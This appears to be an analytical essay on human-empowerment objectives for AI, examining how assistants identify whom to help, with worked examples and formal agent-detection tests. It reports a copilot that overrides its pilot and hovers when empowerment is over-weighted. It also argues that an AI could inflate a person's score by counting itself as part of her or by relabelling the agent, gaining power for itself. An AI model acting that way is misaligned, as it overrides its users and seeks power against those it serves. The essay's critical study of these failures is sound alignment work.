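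*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended empowerment to larger environments, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The assistant learns representations of which later states tend to follow which actions, instead of simulating many random futures. The method's "one structural assumption" is that the environment contains "a notion of actions taken by the human agent".

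The paper's theorem linking empowerment to reward also takes the human's identity as given. The theorem concerns an average over many possible goals, which the paper notes could belong to one person or to a whole population. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the guarantee would still hold if a different person took over the human's role in every new episode, as long as the mixture of goals stayed the same. Because the guarantee covers whoever fills the role on average, it does not establish whether any particular person keeps her power.

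### The copilot that would not land

*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used a measure that does not separate the person from the machine. Its first experiment simulated a person trapped by blocks that only an assistant could move. In one set of 100 trials, the person started in the centre of the grid with a block on every side. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from a list of two always succeeded if the true goal was on the list, but only 55% of the time if it was not. When every cell was a possible goal, it succeeded half the time. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, although the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other assistant had the correct list of two. This is good evidence that an assistant can help someone without inferring what they want, but every assistant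 in the comparison was told who the person was.

The researchers next used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot received the player's commands and could override them. It could not observe the landing site, but it earned a reward for landing there and a bonus for the player's empowerment. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers instead simulated ten random trajectories from the current state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

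Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that had no bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported more control over the lander, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The bonus had a small weight. When Du and colleagues made the weight too large, the copilot "tends to override the pilot and focus only on hovering in the air".

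In the discussion under Cannell's essay, one commenter cited the hovering as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. The pilot wants to land, but landing leaves her with fewer options, so a copilot that gives enough weight to options will stop her. Cannell called this a tuning problem, since the copilot did help with the right settings and nearly every machine-learning system fails with the wrong ones. He added that the game was too short for power and value to converge. If fuel were limited, running out meant death, and a safe landing let the pilot live on for years, landing safely would give her the most empowerment.

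The defence that the weight on empowerment can be tuned is weak. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001 because it produced the best performance. They could measure performance by counting landings because they already knew the pilots wanted to land. If an AI maximised empowerment because nobody could specify what people want, its designers would have no such measure to tune against. The successful copilot also earned a separate reward for landing, so the study did not test whether empowerment could replace the goal.

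Cannell's point about the horizon is stronger, since a copilot that considered fuel and the pilot's later life would have good reason to land. But such a copilot would have to measure the pilot's empowerment after she left the spacecraft. The bonus in the experiment could not do that, because it measured the lander's positions. To benefit from a longer horizon, the designers would have to give the AI a way to recognise the pilot outside her vehicle.

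Even during the flight, the bonus did not measure the pilot's own influence. She and the copilot control the same lander, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this couples their empowerment. If the copilot ignores her and hovers, the lander can still go in many directions, so what the researchers called human empowerment can be high even though nothing she does has any effect. One of the simulated pilots never touched the controls, and the bonus still raised its rate of successful landings from 5.9% to 9.7%.

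The dispute thus conflates two faults with different causes. The copilot could override the pilot without penalty because the measure tracked the lander. If the action variable had been the pilot's own commands, ignoring all of them would have reduced her empowerment to zero. But a copilot with the corrected measure might still refuse to land, because it could preserve most of her options for as long as the game lasted by obeying every command except the one to touch down. Identifying the pilot correctly would fix the first fault, but the commenter's objection would still apply to the second.

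### What a label can settle

In all these experiments, the researchers specified the agent in advance with a label in the program or with an input device. This may be good enough for a code editor, because the person at the keyboard is usually the person to help, and a session is too short for her to become a different person. None of these assistants had to work out for itself whom to help, so the results are evidence only that an assistant can be useful once someone has told it.

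A fixed label is less reliable when an AI plans over decades, as Cannell's argument requires, because the AI could raise its score by changing who or what the label applies to. The assistants in these experiments could not do this, because their users could not be copied or combined, and no user could hand over the controls to a machine during a game.

To test identification, an experimenter would have to avoid telling the assistant whose empowerment to raise. For example, the assistant might watch a building in which a resident, a cleaning robot and an automatic door all affect what happens, and the experimenter would check whether it chose the resident. A harder version would replace the resident with someone else halfway through, or let her operate the robot by remote control, so that some of the robot's actions were also hers.

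## Where an agent ends and its environment begins

The formula for empowerment takes the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. When a person steers a robot, for example, where we draw that boundary determines whether the robot's movements also count as her actions. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) note in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that a researcher can define actions and sensor readings for "any arbitrary separation between an agent and a world". The formula then returns a number, even if nobody controls the actions.

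Salge and colleagues use an account of causation in which X affects Y if forcing X to take different values changes the probabilities of Y. A barometer needle moves before a storm, but forcing the needle to move does not bring rain, so the needle has no empowerment over the weather. This test excludes mere correlations, but it still counts the lever of an unattended drawbridge, because forcing the lever moves the bridge whether or not anyone normally pulls it. The empowerment formula also takes a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, which assumes that the chooser is free to choose any of them.

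A woman in a coma may still have muscles that work. If we treat her muscle contractions as her actions, she has as much empowerment as when she was awake, because electrodes could still move her arms and legs. To get the right answer, zero, we would have to define her actions as the decisions she can make in her present condition.

The formula does not even determine which side of the boundary is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that the environment also has empowerment, which equals the agent's plasticity. For example, if the weather determines whether a farmer goes out, we can calculate the weather's empowerment over the farmer. An AI could learn a great deal about the world without learning which side is the agent. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes a program that estimated from experience how actions would change the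 state. An AI can use such estimates to predict the result of each action, but only after someone has specified which variables are actions.

### Mirrors, wires and keys

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* discusses several cases in which the simple formula gives the wrong answer. Cannell calls them Cartesian objections, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. The formula similarly treats an agent as a black box outside the world that can always send any signal. Real agents are part of the world, so events in it can affect them.

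The mirror is the easiest case to repair. Suppose a robot's arm has 16 positions and its camera cannot see the arm. If we measure empowerment by the robot's influence on the camera image, the robot has 0 bits, because moving the arm doesn't change the image. A mirror that lets the camera see the arm raises this to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, although the robot can do nothing new. An echo command has the same effect in a text environment. An agent that types ten lower-case letters and reads them back has 10 × log₂ 26, or about 47 bits. An AI that used this measure to increase people's empowerment could raise their scores by filling their homes with mirrors. Cannell remarks that people already find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality.

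If we measure influence on the state of the world instead, the robot has 4 bits with or without the mirror, because the arm's position determines the reflection. The echo is harder to remove completely, since text on a screen is also part of the world. Cannell claims only that measuring states "largely avoids" the problem, because what an agent senses is a small part of the whole state. The drawback is that a measure based on states also counts effects a person never finds out about, whereas the original measure counted only effects she could perceive. If an unmarked switch in her kitchen operates a lamp on another continent, it gives her 1 bit.

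Measuring states does not help with Cannell's example of an unplugged output wire, in which a controller sends signals along a wire to a motor that opens or closes a valve. Once the wire is unplugged, the controller can no longer affect the valve. If we take the controller's signals as the actions, and our model of the world includes the unplugged wire, empowerment correctly falls from 1 bit to zero. If we take the motor's movements as the actions, it remains 1 bit, because the motor would still move the valve if anything drove it. The mistake is in what we choose as the channel's input, so changing what we measure as its output cannot correct it. Cannell's remedy is for the AI to learn a model of itself that represents its actions by their predicted physical influence rather than by a fixed location in its memory. For people, the AI would need an equally realistic model of their bodies.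 Otherwise it might count walking among the options of someone with a severed spinal cord.

Cannell's example of the cryptocurrency fortune also requires a model of the mind. Suppose two women sit at identical computers, and one of them owns an account with a 64-character key. She can type the key and then spend the money in any of a thousand ways. The other woman does not know the key and has no realistic chance of guessing it, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys if each character has 16 possible values. But the same keystrokes would have the same effects on her computer, so she can reach the same thousand outcomes, and the formula gives both women the same empowerment. Every link in the channel works, and the money is a real part of the world's state. To tell the women apart, the AI has to know which sequences of keystrokes each of them could come up with.

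Cannell doubts that these cases matter much for AI safety, because any powerful AI would have to deal with them to pursue even its own empowerment. However, an AI could have a model of where its own actions begin and still not know where a person's begin.

### An assistant counted as part of the person

Suppose that a woman's flat has eight temperature settings. A button on the wall lets her switch between two of them, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. A digital assistant can select any of the eight, and its choice overrides the button. Her empowerment depends on how the assistant behaves, but only if we keep the two of them separate:

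| What the assistant does | Empowerment of the woman alone | Empowerment of the woman and assistant together |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out all her requests | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Stays idle | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Ignores her and makes its own choice | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The right-hand column never changes because the formula takes the maximum over everything the pair could do, and the assistant could always select any of the eight settings. An AI that maximised this number would have a reason to give the assistant more settings, but no reason to make it listen to the woman. With 1,024 settings, the pair would have 10 bits even if she could not change the temperature. The Lunar Lander copilot had a similar fault, since its bonus measured where the lander could go regardless of who was steering.

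Drawing the line too widely can never make the number smaller, provided that we count the same outcomes. Let A be the woman's actions, B the assistant's and S the outcome. Then

I(A,B;S) = I(A;S) + I(B;S|A),

where the last term is the information that the assistant's actions add once we know the woman's. That term is never negative, so the pair has at least as much empowerment as the woman alone.

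It is dangerous if an AI can influence where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, because a larger agent will usually get a higher empowerment score. In the extreme case, the AI counts itself as part of the person it serves. It can then raise her empowerment by increasing its own power, which turns altruistic empowerment into selfish empowerment.

### Tools, prostheses and delegates

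Drawing the agent's boundary tightly around the person avoids this inflation, and her tools can still count towards her empowerment. Salge and colleagues open their introduction to empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they currently have no bottle to open. We can explain this without treating the corkscrew as part of its owner. If she has a bottle of wine but no corkscrew, the bottle stays shut whatever she does with her hands. With a corkscrew, she can choose whether the bottle is open or shut, so her hands have 1 bit more influence.

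The same reasoning applies to a prosthetic arm that responds to signals from its user's nerves. Suppose she can use it to pick up either of two objects, and it takes the one she intends nine times out of ten. If we draw the line at her nerves, she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment because the arm's errors make the channel noisy, and an AI using this measure would have a reason to repair the arm. If we count the arm's movements as her actions, she has a full bit because the measure no longer includes the errors.

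But the boundary must not exclude any of the agent's means of acting. If the AI counts only muscle movements as a woman's actions, it will miss everything she does through an implant that reads signals directly from her brain. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) say in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that a suitable measure should carry over, at least to some extent, when an agent's body changes during its lifetime. Empowerment does carry over, but someone still has to redefine the actions after the change.

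The simulated agents could also modify their surroundings, as people do when they want more options. A wheelchair user may reach a building's entrance because she has a better chair or because someone has built a ramp. If we measure empowerment from her decisions outwards, we don't have to count the chair or the ramp as part of her. It is less clear where her decisions begin, because a tremor or a slip of the tongue originates in her nervous system without being a choice.

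Delegates are more difficult because the best ones do not wait for instructions. Suppose the assistant in the flat has learned which temperature the woman likes and sets it without consulting her. If it would do the same whatever she did, she has no influence over the temperature, and a line drawn tightly around her gives her 0 bits even though she is comfortable. Including the assistant in the agent gives 3 bits, but it would also give 3 bits if the assistant kept her freezing. Neither line distinguishes a loyal delegate from a disloyal one when both act on their own initiative. To distinguish them, the AI would have to know what she wants, and empowerment was supposed to work without that knowledge.

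### Eight buttons without labels

Even a perfectly placed boundary between agent and environment does not answer the objection about the box that encrypts a person's actions. In a small version of that case, a woman has eight buttons, each leading to a different outcome. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether or not she knows which button does what. Yet her chance of getting the outcome she wants is 1 if she knows and 1/8 if she does not.

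There are 8! = 40,320 ways to wire the buttons to the outcomes, and all of them have the same capacity. If she expects the buttons to match a set of labels, only one wiring gives her what she expects from every button. An AI that maximised capacity would be indifferent between that wiring and the other 40,319. It would even prefer sixteen scrambled buttons to eight labelled ones, because the capacity would be 4 bits instead of 3.

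Empowerment theory can represent some of her ignorance. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows the state of the world from that of an agent that does not. Suppose every wiring is equally likely and the woman cannot see which one is in place. From her point of view, each button leads to each outcome with probability 1/8, so her choice of button carries no information about the outcome and she has 0 bits of empowerment. If she can see the wiring, she has 3 bits however the buttons are connected. In general, an agent that knows more about its situation has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that knows less.

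An AI using this version must calculate her empowerment from what she knows, not from what the AI knows. It therefore needs a second boundary, between the information in her senses and memory and the information elsewhere in the world. A wiring diagram helps her if she has memorised it, but not if it is in a locked drawer. A diagram on her phone is a borderline case, as the prosthetic arm was for actions.

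### Measuring the chance of getting what she wants

Heitzig and Potham avoid this kind of problem by replacing capacity with a measure of success. They define a goal as a set of states in which a person would have what she wanted. For each goal g, let C(g) be her goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that she reaches g if she behaves as the AI's model of her predicts. Her individual power is

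I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. For example, someone who can be sure of one goal and has no chance of another is more powerful, by this measure, than someone who has an even chance of each. At ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, the first person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits and the other has log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit.

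Suppose that the woman presses one of the eight buttons once, that each outcome is a possible goal, and that we ignore discounting. If she knows the wiring, C(g) = 1 for every goal and her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she does not know it and presses a button at random, C(g) = 1/8 for every goal. Her power is then

log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = log₂(1/8) = −3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly for this symmetry. They derive the negative value for a person whose actions don't affect the outcome. The woman gets the same value because what she wants doesn't affect the outcome, even though her choice of button does. The value also depends on how she behaves. If she always pressed the same button, she would be certain to reach one goal and have no chance of reaching the other seven, so her power would be 0 bits.

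The negative scores arise only in this simplified setting. In the full theory, every state of the world, including her present one, must fulfil at least one possible goal. If we add her present state as a ninth goal that she has already reached, her power is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, when she knows the wiring and log₂(1 + 1/8), or about 0.17 bits, when she does not. She still has more power when she knows the wiring, but by a smaller margin.

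The measure also gives little weight to options that a person is unlikely to find. The fortune behind an unknown key adds almost nothing to her power, because her chance of reaching it is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Long menus can even reduce her power. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best menu for her has 19 options, because with more, she would make mistakes too often. An AI that maximised capacity would add options without limit.

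All these improvements come from the model of her behaviour. In the simple version that Heitzig and Potham suggest, she sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose the action that looks best to her, given her beliefs about what other people will do. The AI might observe her to estimate how reliably she chooses that action. But it has to know whose habits, beliefs and choices it is estimating, and Heitzig and Potham's framework supplies a list of people and the actions available to each.

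Suppose the assistant in the flat ignores the woman and picks one of the eight temperatures at random. If the AI models her correctly, each temperature she might want has a 1/8 chance, and her power is −3 bits. If it treats her and the assistant as one agent that can select any temperature it wants, C(g) is 1 for every goal, and it calculates her power as 3 bits again. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI might end up with convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. Crediting a person with her assistant's abilities would be an example.

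### Boundaries that agents maintain themselves

In every example so far, a designer has chosen the boundary between agent and environment. Living things seem to create their own. A cell, for example, continually rebuilds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Enactive AI tries to give artificial agents similar independence. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agents as systems that produce and maintain themselves, so that events are good or bad for them depending on whether those events help them survive. If self-maintenance also determined people's boundaries, an AI could discover those boundaries without anyone having to specify them.

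Guckelsberger and Salge examined whether maximising empowerment would make an artificial agent enactive. They argue that an agent with no empowerment cannot regain any without outside help, and that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to continue doing so. They consider positive empowerment a better sign of survival than, say, a charged battery, because in their view switching off a robot always reduces its empowerment to zero but can leave its battery full. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly connects greater empowerment with an agent's capacity to keep itself intact and avoid death.

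The claim about the robot is true only if we draw the line between agent and environment in the right place. If someone disables the robot's controller but leaves its motors powered, and we count the motors' movements as its actions, the formula gives the same result as before. The robot is then like the comatose woman with working muscles. We cannot use its empowerment to find the line, because we need the line to tell whether its empowerment is zero.

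Enactive theory requires an agent to form a unit distinct from its surroundings, and Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that their argument assumes "such a boundary has been somehow established". They also find it unclear whether an agent that emerged by itself and maximised empowerment would maintain the boundary, since its incentives might lead it to do something else. They describe simulations by Klyubin and colleagues in which a genetic algorithm used empowerment to select an agent's sensors and actuators, which changed how the agent was connected to the world.

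Self-maintenance might not pick out the intended person, because her gut bacteria also maintain themselves, and so, in a looser sense, does the company she works for. An AI looking for self-maintaining systems would find all three and still have to decide which one to empower. Guckelsberger and Salge add that, outside biochemistry, researchers had no way to test whether a system forms a unit of the required kind.

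## Formal tests for finding agents

Several researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough for a program to find agents in a description of the world. An AI with a reliable test would not need a designer to label the people in its world model. Most tests examine how a system behaves, while others look for patterns that hold together over time. The tests also differ in how much someone has to specify beforehand.

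### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. We predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, but we predict a chess player by assuming that she wants to win. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this distinction into a calculation. The input is a record of everything a system received and did. If the system is a device, a rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. Both hypotheses start with a probability of 1/2, and Bayes' rule then gives

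P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability of the record over all the goals an agent might have, and M_d is the average over all possible devices. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simple explanations count for more.

In their demonstration, an object moves around a grid containing four balloons, each a possible goal. A device reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the cell ahead. Suppose the object is moving right and takes ten more steps to the right through empty cells, straight towards the red balloon and no other. An agent that wants the red balloon makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of ten perfect moves is 1/11. The probability that red is the goal is 1/4, so M_g is about 1/44. A device could favour any of four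 moves, and averaging over how strongly it favours each one gives M_d = 1/286. The object is therefore about 87% likely to be an agent. If it carried on in the same direction long after passing the balloon, that probability would fall to almost zero. Orseau and colleagues also let agents change their goals occasionally, so someone who turns back for her umbrella can still count as an agent.

A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as a device ("heat when the temperature is below the setting") or as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). Part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its internal numbers, even though it chooses moves without looking ahead.

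This calculation can separate a person from a stone only after someone has pointed to each of them, because Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system". It also uses only a record of what the system did, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could pass for an agent that wants to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Discovering Agents* and proposed a test that does not classify the rock as an agent.

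### Changing the consequences

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

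The test requires a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. Each ordinary variable, such as an animal's position, comes with a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The test produces a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities (things an agent wants for their own sake) and assigns each of these to an agent.

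Kenton and colleagues explain the procedure with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

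If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so it chooses right.

The experimenter now changes one mechanism at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. When the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the mouse switches to choosing left, which now gives it better odds. It also switches if the cheese's probability is unchanged but the ice carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose three times in four. The mouse's way of choosing therefore responds to both mechanisms.

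Two more experiments show why the mouse responds. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In the second, the experimenter restores the original rule for the cheese but puts the mouse on a random square, regardless of what it chooses. The mouse stops adapting to the cheese's location, so it had been making its choice for the consequences. The procedure classifies the choice as a decision, getting the cheese as a utility, and the position as neither.

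Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. The experiments would be laborious in practice. The simplest version compares every pair of variables under every combination of values of the others, which could take about 100 million comparisons for ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms with two values each. The researchers mention that faster methods exist.

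People pass this test easily because they usually adapt when told that their actions will have different results. The test also gives the right answer in some cases where the empowerment formula fails. The lever of an unattended drawbridge doesn't adapt when we change what it controls, and neither do the muscles of a woman in a coma, so both fail the test.

A thermostat also fails the test, because if an engineer converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the device on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that when an AI system learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished system generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt. *Agentic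 AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences.

### Sorting decisions into agents

The procedure counts agents by linking each decision to the utilities it serves. The decisions and utilities in each connected group belong to one agent. For example, if a robot makes two moves in pursuit of one reward, both moves belong to the same agent.

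This rule can count one person as two agents. Suppose a woman plays chess and grows tomatoes, and neither activity affects the other or any goal they have in common. The procedure would identify the chess player and the gardener as separate agents. Kenton and colleagues point out that experiments could not distinguish one agent with two independent concerns from two agents, so they assume that only separate agents make their decisions independently.

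The procedure can also merge two agents into one. In a standard model called an assistance game, a person and a robot share one utility, but only the person knows exactly what it is. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it, perhaps with a condition called sufficient recall, which rules out circular dependence among one agent's own decision rules.

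This error would be serious for altruistic empowerment because an ideal assistant wants exactly what its user wants. The procedure would therefore treat the two as one agent, and the assistant could again raise the user's score by gaining power for itself.

A third kind of error is failing to identify an agent. For example, an employer's bonus for hard work might affect only the worker's income, while the worker's effort affects both that income and the employer's profit. The worker decides how hard to work before seeing this year's bonus, but knows what the employer usually pays. The employer's choice of bonus affects the employer's profit only because the worker anticipates it. The procedure misses the employer because it looks for decisions that affect the decision-maker's own utility more directly. An AI that relied on it might therefore overlook people who get things done mainly by giving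 others a reason to do them.

### Measuring how goal-directed something is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. The user chooses some variables as possible decisions and a utility function as a possible goal. The score reflects how much better we can predict the decisions by assuming they serve the goal than by guessing at random.

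An agent can pursue a goal badly, so the prediction must allow for incompetence. For each possible level of success, the method constructs the most random behaviour that achieves it. It then picks the one that best predicts what the system does.

Their mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to that choice. Compared with a coin toss, this saves

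1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

per decision. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

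If the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. The researchers tried both versions on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a corner without going over a cliff. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score for the known goal fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01. In another experiment, every agent behaved optimally, but the researchers made the goal easier by enlarging the target. The score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, so a low score does not show that a system lacks one.

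Two members of this team, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and the new paper criticises the earlier test. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism, so the same mouse and cheese can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. The earlier test finds an agent only in the diagram that includes them, whereas the new score is the same for both.

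Kenton and colleagues give some content to the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary events by suggesting that a mechanism stays fixed over many trials, so that an agent has time to learn about it. But this does not determine which of the two a week-long cold spell is.

Unlike the older measure, the newer one uses only the behaviour that occurs under present conditions, so it may identify a wrong goal that happens to fit this behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their newer measure to experiments like those in the older one might correct this.

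### How the variables determine the agents

Both methods depend on which variables someone chooses to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer that someone designs on paper and then has built. The full description has three variables: the blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. In this description, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the finished thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

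None of these descriptions is false. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and conclude that whether something is a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent". Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground.

The number of agents the procedure finds can also depend on how the system is described. One common design for a learning program has two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose an action. In a detailed description, the procedure finds two agents, because the critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. In a coarser description that leaves out the critic's predictions, it finds one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

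The newer measure can give misleading scores if the target variables are poorly chosen. Any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score if we treat its own actions as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be too low.

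### Patterns that move

A variable called "the mouse's choice" presupposes a mouse. In his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) instead starts with a collection of variables that change step by step according to fixed probabilities, with no individuals marked out. He defines an agent as a distinct entity within this larger system that perceives, acts and pursues goals. His supervisors, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, were two of the three researchers who introduced empowerment.

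One such system is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its neighbours. A small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. After a few steps it occupies none of its original cells, yet we still call it the same glider. Living things also replace their material over time.

The usual formula for empowerment represents an agent by a set of variables, such as the contents of a robot's memory at each moment. The set could include different cells at different times, but it would be the same set in every possible course of events. This doesn't suit a glider in the Game of Life, which could have gone elsewhere or never formed. Biehl therefore represents an entity as a pattern of particular values at particular places and times. A woman, for example, would be something like "on the stairs at noon and in the kitchen at one", with every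 detail filled in.

Most such patterns are not things. For example, half a glider and a distant group of cells together form a pattern. Biehl calls the task of selecting the genuine entities the problem of identity. One approach uses a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives us no further information about the outside. A biological cell's membrane might play this role. The neuroscientist Karl Friston used Markov blankets in a 2013 account of living organisms.

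Biehl objects that this approach, at least as Friston formulated it, doesn't determine whether an entity at one moment is the same as an entity at the next. If two similar patterns collide and one emerges, the approach doesn't determine which of them survived. Markov blankets are also too common to identify agents. Kenton and colleagues find no agents in a system where X causes Y and Y causes Z. Yet Y is a Markov blanket around X, because once we know Y, X gives no further information about Z.

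Biehl's own criterion covers space and time together. A pattern is an entity if each part of it makes the rest more probable, however we divide it. To test this, we calculate

ι = min log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ],

where the minimum is over all ways of dividing the pattern into two or more parts. The pattern is an entity if ι is greater than zero.

For example, suppose a woman's body is in the kitchen with probability 0.1, and her attached arm is there exactly when her body is. The whole has a probability of 0.1, but the product of the two parts' probabilities is only 0.01, so ι = log₂(0.1/0.01) = log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Now suppose the pattern also includes a chair that is in the kitchen half the time, whether or not she is. If we split this pattern into the woman and the chair, the probability of the whole and the product of the parts' probabilities are both 0.05.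 The logarithm of their ratio is zero, so the woman with the chair is not an entity.

The same calculation applies across time, since a woman's presence in the kitchen now makes it more probable that she will be nearby in a minute. This gives a criterion of identity that doesn't require her to keep the same atoms. However, the criterion may be too generous, because a mother today and her daughter in thirty years also make each other more probable, although they are different people.

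Soap bubbles also satisfy the criterion, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other entities. Biehl defines perception and action for entities but not the pursuit of goals, and he leaves birth, death, growth and replication for later work. His worked examples contain only two variables at each time step, because the number of ways to divide a pattern grows from 115,975 for a pattern with ten values to about 50 trillion for one with twenty.

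### A woman, her hand, her thermostat and her household

This example shows how much the tests disagree. Ann and Ben share a house. Every morning Ann looks at the weather and decides whether to set the heating to high or low, and her hand turns the dial. Ben decides whether to open the windows. A thermostat turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below the setting. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose correctly nine times in ten, each option is correct half the time, and the thermostat never fails.

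| Test | Ann | Her hand | The thermostat | The household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent | Depends on what counts as its input | Borderline | Agent if it usually pursues one goal |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent | Agent only if the model omits her nerve signals | Agent only together with its designers | One agent if Ann and Ben share a utility, otherwise two |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 1.06 bits |
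| Biehl | Entity | Entity | Entity | Entity if its members tend to be together |

Ann's nerve signals fully determine how her hand moves. If we record those signals as the hand's input, it is plainly a device. If we record only the weather and the hand's movements, it seems to be trying to keep the house comfortable. The result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure also depends on what we record. Suppose an electrician reverses the dial and tells Ann, so her hand starts turning it the other way. If the model includes her nerve signals, only the signals adapt to the new dial and the hand follows them as before, so the procedure identifies the signals as the decision. If the model omits the signals, the procedure identifies the hand's movement as the decision instead.

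The thermostat scores higher than Ann because it makes fewer mistakes. The household scores highest because the measure adds up the evidence from every decision, and Ann's and Ben's choices together provide twice as much evidence as Ann's alone. As with empowerment, a larger system tends to score higher.

Biehl's criterion counts the household as an entity if Ben is more likely than usual to be in the kitchen when Ann is there. Suppose he is there 10% of the time in general but 30% of the time when she is. The pattern of Ann and Ben both being in the kitchen then has ι = log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Ann on her own has a higher value, but the criterion counts both Ann and the household as entities because both values are above zero.

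### Choosing among the candidates

An AI could use these tests to make a shortlist. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would be the most useful because it identifies decisions, and calculating empowerment requires knowing which variables are an agent's actions. With a good model of Ann's nerves, the procedure would exclude her hand and the thermostat, leaving Ann, Ben and perhaps the household.

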